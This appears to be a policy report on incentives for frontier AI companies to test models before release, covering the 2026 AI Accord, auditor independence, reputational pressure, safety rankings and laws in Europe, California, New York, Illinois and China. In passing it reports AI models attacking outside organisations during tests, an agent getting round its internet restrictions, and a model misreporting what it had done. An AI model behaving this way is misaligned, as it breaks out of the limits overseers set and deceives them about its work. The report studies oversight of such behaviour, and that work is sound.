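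The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline and puts no federal agency in charge of checking, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, but did not ask Congress to do so now. On 4 October, Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later. That would be 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

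The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Antitrust rules also helped keep penalties out of Responsible Care. Companies that fear such lawsuits will find it easier to agree on advice than on rules with penalties.

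The companies in the Accord are not quite the same as those that have agreed to government testing.

| Company | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also attended without signing. No Chinese company takes part in either arrangement, so American companies that keep their promises could lose customers to Chinese rivals that made no such promises.

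### Who counts as an auditor?

The external auditor is the only one of the four layers outside the company, so the choice of auditor matters a lot. Desai (2026) objected in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Companies could therefore comply with either a thorough examination or a superficial one.

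Desai gave the example of an evaluator that agrees to look at only a few things, finds them in order and issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, even if the largest risks were outside its scope. The problem is worse if the evaluator helped design the controls it is judging. She proposed minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent check on the quality of audits.

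Her company, Schellman, sells such audits, and strict rules on qualifications would keep out some of its competitors. A second auditor argued similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors have a financial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make them wrong. National Law Review was more favourable to the Accord but also found that it sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test.

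The signatories could agree now that an auditor may not have designed the controls, may not hold shares in the company and must state what it did not examine. These rules about independence don't depend on the technology. There is a case for leaving the rest of the standard open at first. National Law Review pointed out that rules which prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be out of date. Nobody has settled how to audit a frontier model, and a bad standard written hastily might stop auditors from looking for new dangers.

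They would also need to decide what kind of work they are paying for. Under the Accord, an "auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether the company's controls are operating as intended. An accountant can do part of this by checking that the company ran its tests, kept records and followed up on alarms. Finding out whether the model can get around those controls takes someone who knows how to attack it. Desai argued that both skills are necessary and that neither qualifies a person to judge everything. She welcomed a new service from the main American accountants' association and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

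Even a skilled and independent auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to a government tester. If the auditor finds a serious weakness shortly before a launch and the managers dispute it, the company decides whether to delay.

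## Do peer pressure and reputation change when a model is released?

A company that launches a model against its auditor's advice may break no law, but rivals, employees, customers, investors and anyone who ranks companies in public can still penalize it. In the incentive condition, these groups would supply the sanction that the law leaves out. Anthropic relies on this idea and calls it a race to the top. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains the phrase as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them.

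### Who can put pressure on a company?

Rivals may copy a safety practice because it works or because they look bad without it. Employees can press for one too, and they have more influence in AI than in most industries, because few people can build a frontier model and the companies compete for them. Amodei deliberately uses this influence by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* reports his claim that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei benefits if people believe this, and a company can become interested in a practice without being willing to postpone a launch. Mowshowitz added that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name whichever practices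 it is proud of, which may mislead its rivals about what candidates want.

Customers can take their business elsewhere, but many have little reason to do so over a model release. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models. If so, they would hardly notice a delay, and an AI company would lose less business by waiting. They would also hardly notice if it launched a new model without testing it properly. However, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers, and those heavy users may want the newest model most.

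Investors can press AI companies to release models sooner or to take more care. In the filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. That risk gives investors a reason to want faster launches. But Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors who take that warning seriously would want every company to be more careful.

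Changes in companies' behavior would be evidence that peer pressure and reputation influence them if the changes came after the pressure, were larger at companies with more to lose from a bad reputation, and could not be explained equally well by a law or the fear of one. The kind of change also matters, because a company can respond by publishing a document, changing its training schedule or launching later, and only a later launch gives testers more time before release.

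### Crash tests and restaurant grades

Public ratings have changed car design. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys new cars, crashes them and publishes the results. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Federal crash-safety standards did not require this test. The first 11 cars tested were all from expensive brands, and only three earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then changed their designs, and within a few years most new models did well.

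The ratings are the best explanation for that improvement, because it followed the new test and no law required it. But some manufacturers did not make the whole car safer. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well there. The institute began rating the passenger side the next year. An AI company under pressure from a public ranking could likewise improve what the ranking measures and neglect the rest.

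The evidence on restaurants is weaker than it once looked. In January 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that, other things being equal, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. For years the study was a standard example of how disclosure makes companies behave better.

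In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed that the grades had caused the fall in illness. The effect disappeared when they collected more hospital data and added the illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen afterwards anyway. Other counties there had the same fall without changing how they graded restaurants.

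Their result does not cast doubt on the rise in inspection scores. But inspectors give those scores knowing that a point or two may decide whether a restaurant gets an A, so higher scores are weaker evidence of clean kitchens than a fall in illness would have been. AI safety has no equivalent of the hospital records, so nobody can check a ranking of AI companies against the harm they avoided.

### What the industry copied from Anthropic

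Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes it as the first safety framework of its kind and says that other leading companies followed. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The timing is consistent with companies copying one another, but also with government pressure. Companies made their first promises to the White House two months before Anthropic published its policy, and Britain asked companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The later frameworks are even weaker evidence of copying, because companies began promising governments in Seoul in May 2024 that they would write them.

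At first the frameworks mainly changed paperwork. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described the companies' commitments as often relatively vague, with little justification, and explicitly preliminary. He thought this was a reasonable way to begin, because a company can try a rough rule, notice what is wrong with it and improve it faster than researchers can design a good one from scratch. (He has since joined Anthropic.)

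The frameworks later affected how companies released some models. After tests suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, Anthropic's framework led the company to add stronger protections than any earlier model had. Anthropic still released the model, in May 2025.

Peer pressure has not led every developer to report safety tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying report mentioned no safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so testing before release matters more for it than for a model available only through its developer. The article considered v3.2 probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that such releases give American companies an excuse to cut corners.

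DeepSeek depends less on American recruits and favourable American press coverage than Anthropic's American rivals do, so its behaviour fits the idea that companies change more when they are more exposed to reputational pressure. But American lawmakers also have less power over DeepSeek, so we can't tell from this comparison whether reputation or fear of regulation explains the difference.

Companies have been slower to copy each other's decisions to wait. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released increasingly large versions until the full one came out that November. OpenAI's policy director hoped others would follow this example. Instead, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Competing companies could adopt that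 practice much more easily because they could still launch their models.

Anthropic again withheld a model in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to defensive cybersecurity work by selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The partners had access well before June, so only the wider release was delayed the full four months. Even so, Anthropic did change how it released the model, apparently to its competitive disadvantage.

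Amodei mentioned Mythos in October while answering Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who had listed nine actions by Anthropic that he said undermined its commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepted that the choices Amodei cited had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that summer may have followed Anthropic's example, though OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request.

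### Do rankings move the companies at the bottom?

The best-known ranking is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades each company from A to F, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. These are the overall grades from the first three editions.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
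|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

Meta and xAI both published safety frameworks soon after receiving poor grades in the index, but both had other reasons to publish. Meta received the only F in December 2024, published its first framework two months later and rose to a D. It had already promised in Seoul to publish one by that month. xAI published its finished framework in August 2025, a month after receiving a D. By then it had missed its own deadline and been criticized for launching Grok 4 without a safety report, and new European duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect that month.

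After those first steps, Meta and xAI stayed at D, while OpenAI, which had started higher, rose further. If embarrassment were driving the changes, the companies at the bottom should have kept improving. Those companies, or their customers and recruits, may care less about what safety experts think. The institute also changed its questions and its panel between editions, so a small rise in a grade may not reflect a change in a company's conduct.

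The index also differs from a crash rating, which a car maker can improve only by building a different car. An AI company can earn a better grade by publishing a policy or answering the survey more fully, and neither delays a launch.

### Why OpenAI matched Anthropic in September but not in June

In early June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still took different public positions. Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

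Employees at AI companies added to the pressure with a letter in July, the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training, though it is hard to say whether the letter or the attack did more to cause this. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists attacks on outside organisations by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Fear of bad publicity may have affected when the public heard about the attacks, but there is no sign that it affected when Google released a model.

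On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Altman endorsed the plan within hours, and OpenAI made the same commitment.

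This is the clearest case of one AI company copying another. Anthropic's promise was specific, OpenAI copied it almost at once, and no American law required either company to act. But Anthropic had also called for restraint in June, without persuading OpenAI. By September the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI much more reason to reassure people, and Amodei named the same attack as one of two developments that had convinced him to write the essay. The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic's example mattered because the attack had already made it embarrassing for OpenAI to refuse.

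The pledges gave outsiders more access to the companies, though less than promised. WPXI reported that METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. An outsider could not have learned this from published models. But Mowshowitz wrote that neither company had given evaluators the full access of an employee, because protecting trade secrets made it expensive and inconvenient.

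An embedded evaluator changes incentives by raising the chance that somebody notices a skipped test, but cannot stop a launch. Amodei's essay also proposed that companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, though he said this would need an exemption from American antitrust law. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's October filing to investors, where Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators but treated slower development as a matter for the whole industry.

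### A cancelled launch

On 28 September, it became public that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision went further than a pledge because it affected a model that was nearly ready for customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the model sometimes misreported what it had and hadn't done, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

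OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing. Employees did more here than any outside ranking could have, because they saw the results before the launch and worked where the decision was made. Outsiders would have had to find the faults after the launch.

It is less clear that reputation caused the cancellation. A model that misreported its own work would have harmed customers directly, which fits Altman's description of a normal business decision. The cancellation also came days after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions, and while Florida's attorney general was pressing the company. Any of these could have been reason enough. Cancelling also cost less than it appears, since OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, which would preserve much of its investment.

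OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). In the meantime, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten it on a general index at a lower price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

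OpenAI's restraint gave Anthropic an opportunity to hold back too. Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic release no new top model until about the end of the year unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another rival caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Because Google also had a new model, Anthropic could argue that the condition for waiting no longer held. Still, the episode would give little encouragement to a company that expected others to match its restraint.

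### Anthropic's delay in November

Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were raising doubts about models that nobody outside the companies had used. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Others debated whether the companies should ever release their newest models to the public or keep them for internal use, Tom's Hardware reported in *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. OpenAI said it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal did not automatically make it safe.

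On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The National mistakenly reported this as a postponed release. Anthropic had separately paused general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches described this more narrowly, as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic had better software for detecting misuse. The hold did not cover models Anthropic was already selling, including the two it had launched three weeks earlier and Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September.

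Some of the work behind the delay is concrete. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check when pretraining begins. Tech Trenches was scathing about the announcement but still believed Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk.

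That filing gives an earlier and less public-spirited reason for the delay. In October, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Thieves would hurt the public if they misused a stolen model, but they would also take Anthropic's most valuable asset. The company therefore had a reason to pay for better security even if nobody was watching, as a chemical company does to prevent explosions at its own plant.

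Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. But the filing disclosed that four models had got into real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. The company also had reason to expect new laws. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026) reported that the Democrats had swept Congress in the midterm elections, which investors thought made tighter regulation possible. The new Congress was due to meet in January and take up AI regulation again. A company that expects a law may act early to influence it or prepare for it.

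OpenAI did not announce a matching delay that day. Instead, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, published a post calling for common standards for superintelligence and for safeguards before companies deploy more capable systems, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*.

The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay had other possible causes. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that follow an index must buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also cites reports of a coming announcement about encryption and speculation about strong revenue in November as influences. The shares had also risen on the two previous trading days.

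The share price was swinging widely, falling as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reaching $123.20 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). The filing had disclosed the delay to investors five weeks before the essay. The price does not show that they saw no cost in the delay, because the shares might have risen further without it. But the disclosure did not frighten investors away, since Anthropic went on to complete the largest stock market listing on record.

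Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a new frontier model, during which it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work, and it decides which research falls into each category. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has accepted voluntarily is about a sixth to a quarter as long. He calls the 14 days an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen the period.

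## Which laws already require testing or assessment before release?

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to test them, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait is a company rule that Anthropic can shorten at any time. American states mostly require large AI companies to disclose what they tested, and let the companies choose the tests. This can still change what a company does, because a company that skipped its tests must admit it or lie. In China, companies cannot release a chatbot to the public until officials accept its test results, though the tests mainly cover what the chatbot says.

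| Law | Duty before release | Who checks | Power to block | Largest penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model; assess and reduce its risks | The European Commission's AI Office | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a summary of risk assessments by the time of release | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
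| New York, RAISE Act | The same, and file a statement of ownership | An office in the Department of Financial Services | None based on a test result | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as New York | An independent auditor, once a year | None based on a test result | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| China, rules on public generative AI | Pass safety tests and file with the regulator | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |

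The European and American laws apply to models based on the number of calculations used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ in Europe and 10²⁶ in the three states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the American threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A company can count calculations before anyone has tested the model, so it knows early whether the law applies. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, because a company can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computing. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's law every year. These can include changes to the threshold.

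### Europe's duty to test

The AI Act's testing requirement covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk from a model's high-impact capabilities that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model above the computing threshold poses such a risk, though its maker can contest this. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

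*Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires the maker to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. The maker must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. But the article does not specify any tests or how long they should last, and few standardised protocols exist.

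In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter supplies much of the missing detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show the Commission how else it will meet its legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code requires signatories to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The manipulation assessment restores much of the persuasion testing that OpenAI had dropped from its own safety framework three months before the code was published.

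A signatory may release a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for that judgement. It must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or the signatory searched early and still cannot find qualified evaluators.

The company then sends the AI Office a report with its results and its reasons for going ahead, due by the time the model enters the market. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. It doesn't have to wait for a reply before launching. Officials could receive the full report three weeks after customers get the model, about as late as Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

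The AI Act may also cover some internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company can count as having placed a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless they use a model with systemic risk. The Act may still not cover a model that researchers only run in a laboratory, outside any such system.

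Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. No fine or withdrawal order under these powers is publicly known, but the powers are only four months old. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

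### What the European fine is worth

Suppose the company in the earlier example has a turnover of $40 billion. The maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.2 billion. If there is a one in two chance that somebody notices the skipped tests, the expected fine is $600 million, three times the $200 million needed to satisfy the incentive condition. A one in six chance of detection would still bring the expected fine to $200 million.

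But 3% is the maximum, and the Commission must keep each fine proportionate to the breach. With the same chance of detection, a fine of 1% of turnover would only just reach $200 million. Fines are also based on turnover in the previous financial year, which understates the size of a fast-growing company. If that turnover was below about $13 billion, even the maximum fine would fall short, though a smaller company might have less to gain from an early release.

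A company can also launch in the United States first and in Europe after it finishes testing. It then loses only its early European sales, so the European rule removes only part of what it gains by releasing early.

### California: writing the rules and keeping them

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not specify which tests they must run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

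When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can still release the model if none were, as long as it says so. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and the section on penalties applies only to large developers. A start-up could therefore release a dangerous model without publishing any safety assessment.

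SB 53 turns some of large developers' voluntary commitments into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework to test for biological weapons risks before each release, the state can sue it for skipping those tests. But the company can weaken the promise, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could release a model before explaining the change.

Google and xAI would have broken this law by publishing their reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 late, if the models were above the computing threshold and the law had been in force. Calling a model "experimental" would not have exempted Google, because the duty applies whenever a developer gives outsiders a model to use. That includes previews for selected customers, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

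The Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex a month after SB 53 took effect. If OpenAI broke its own framework, as the group alleged, it also broke the law. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The law gives companies a reason to keep such wording ambiguous, because vague promises are harder to enforce. Only the Attorney General can sue, and no lawsuit is publicly known so far.

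SB 53's penalty would hardly affect a decision to release. If a violation has a one in two chance of being detected, the largest fine for a single violation has an expected cost of $500,000, which is one four-hundredth of what the example requires. The law could have much more effect by making skipped tests easier to notice, but almost all of the sanction would still have to come from customers, investors or a court in another case.

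Several parts of the law make detection more likely. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. Employees who manage the most serious risks can report violations to the Attorney General without losing their jobs. This protection is for employees, so it may not cover an embedded evaluator who works for another organisation. At Peach Bottom, engineers from another company reported the sleeping operators.

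### A year of "trust but verify"

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, call SB 53 an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may fix bad rules in place, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and leaves officials to verify it. (One contributor to the report has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

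Verification is still the weaker part of California's SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That is a little harsh, since companies must also publish results and can be fined for breaking their frameworks. But the law doesn't require any official to repeat the tests. Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they regard the law as a first step.

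SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

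The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. It started in a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Europe's code is broader here, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, and the state's first public report on incidents, with companies' names removed, is not due before January 2027. We can therefore learn little from the law's first year about whether companies tested more carefully.

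### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of the 15 days in SB 53. It also lets a state office write further rules on reporting and publication.

One section, which resembles a licensing requirement, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no test results. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so a company that launched 90 days before filing would owe $90,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

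The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final law. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the final amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's governor also rejected a stronger bill, vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. According to Stanford Law School, that bill would have included bans on deployment and mandatory audits. He signed SB 53 a year later, and it has neither.

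Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent auditors to check companies' compliance. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles several points about auditors that the Accord leaves open. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors must have access to people with expertise in frontier models. They may see unredacted documents, though the company can stop them from taking notes or copies away.

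The auditor must report any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These requirements could make violations much more likely to be detected. Another law firm, Akerman, points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether companies follow their own frameworks.

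But the audit happens once a year, not before each release. If a company skips a test and releases a model in February, and the auditor arrives the following January, customers will have had the model for eleven months. The auditor also judges whether the company followed its own rules, not whether the model is safe. Responsible Care's auditors had a similar task and no measurable effect, but Illinois at least adds published findings and a fine for breaking the framework.

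### California's auditors without compulsory audits

In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may check AI companies. Under the first, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which must have technical expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. The law states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

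Under an earlier version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have encouraged companies to get certified, but it would also have reduced the damages they could expect to pay, and so weakened their incentive to take more care than certification required. In the final law, an audit under an approved standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

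The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell a covered audit without registering. Legislators weakened the law's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while working on the audit. Auditors who hope to work for a company later may still be reluctant to displease it.

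Legislators also changed the definition of a covered audit in SB 813. An earlier version defined it as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for safety or reliability. The final version covers only the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that a company ran its tests as planned without showing whether the tests were good.

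### China: approval before launch

In China, a company needs official acceptance before it offers certain AI services to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply this rule to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. The company tests its service, or pays an outside body to do so, and files the results with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can test the service themselves before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

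The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it sets the tests that companies use for their filings.

| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable across 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
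| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The company draws random samples from these banks, including at least 1,000 questions for the first test. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to those 1,000 questions and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it is far too high for instructions on making a virus. The third test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

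The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group includes threats to state power, terrorism and violence. None of the required tests measures whether a model can break into a protected network or escape its developer's control. An earlier technical document, from 2024, told companies to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

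Regulators in China can stop a service that has not completed its filing, and local offices have acted against websites that offered chatbots without a filing. A company therefore cannot legally gain customers at home by launching before its filing is complete. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not a company's internal use. It is unclear whether a company offers such a service when it publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download.

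## How would the proposed testing requirements work?

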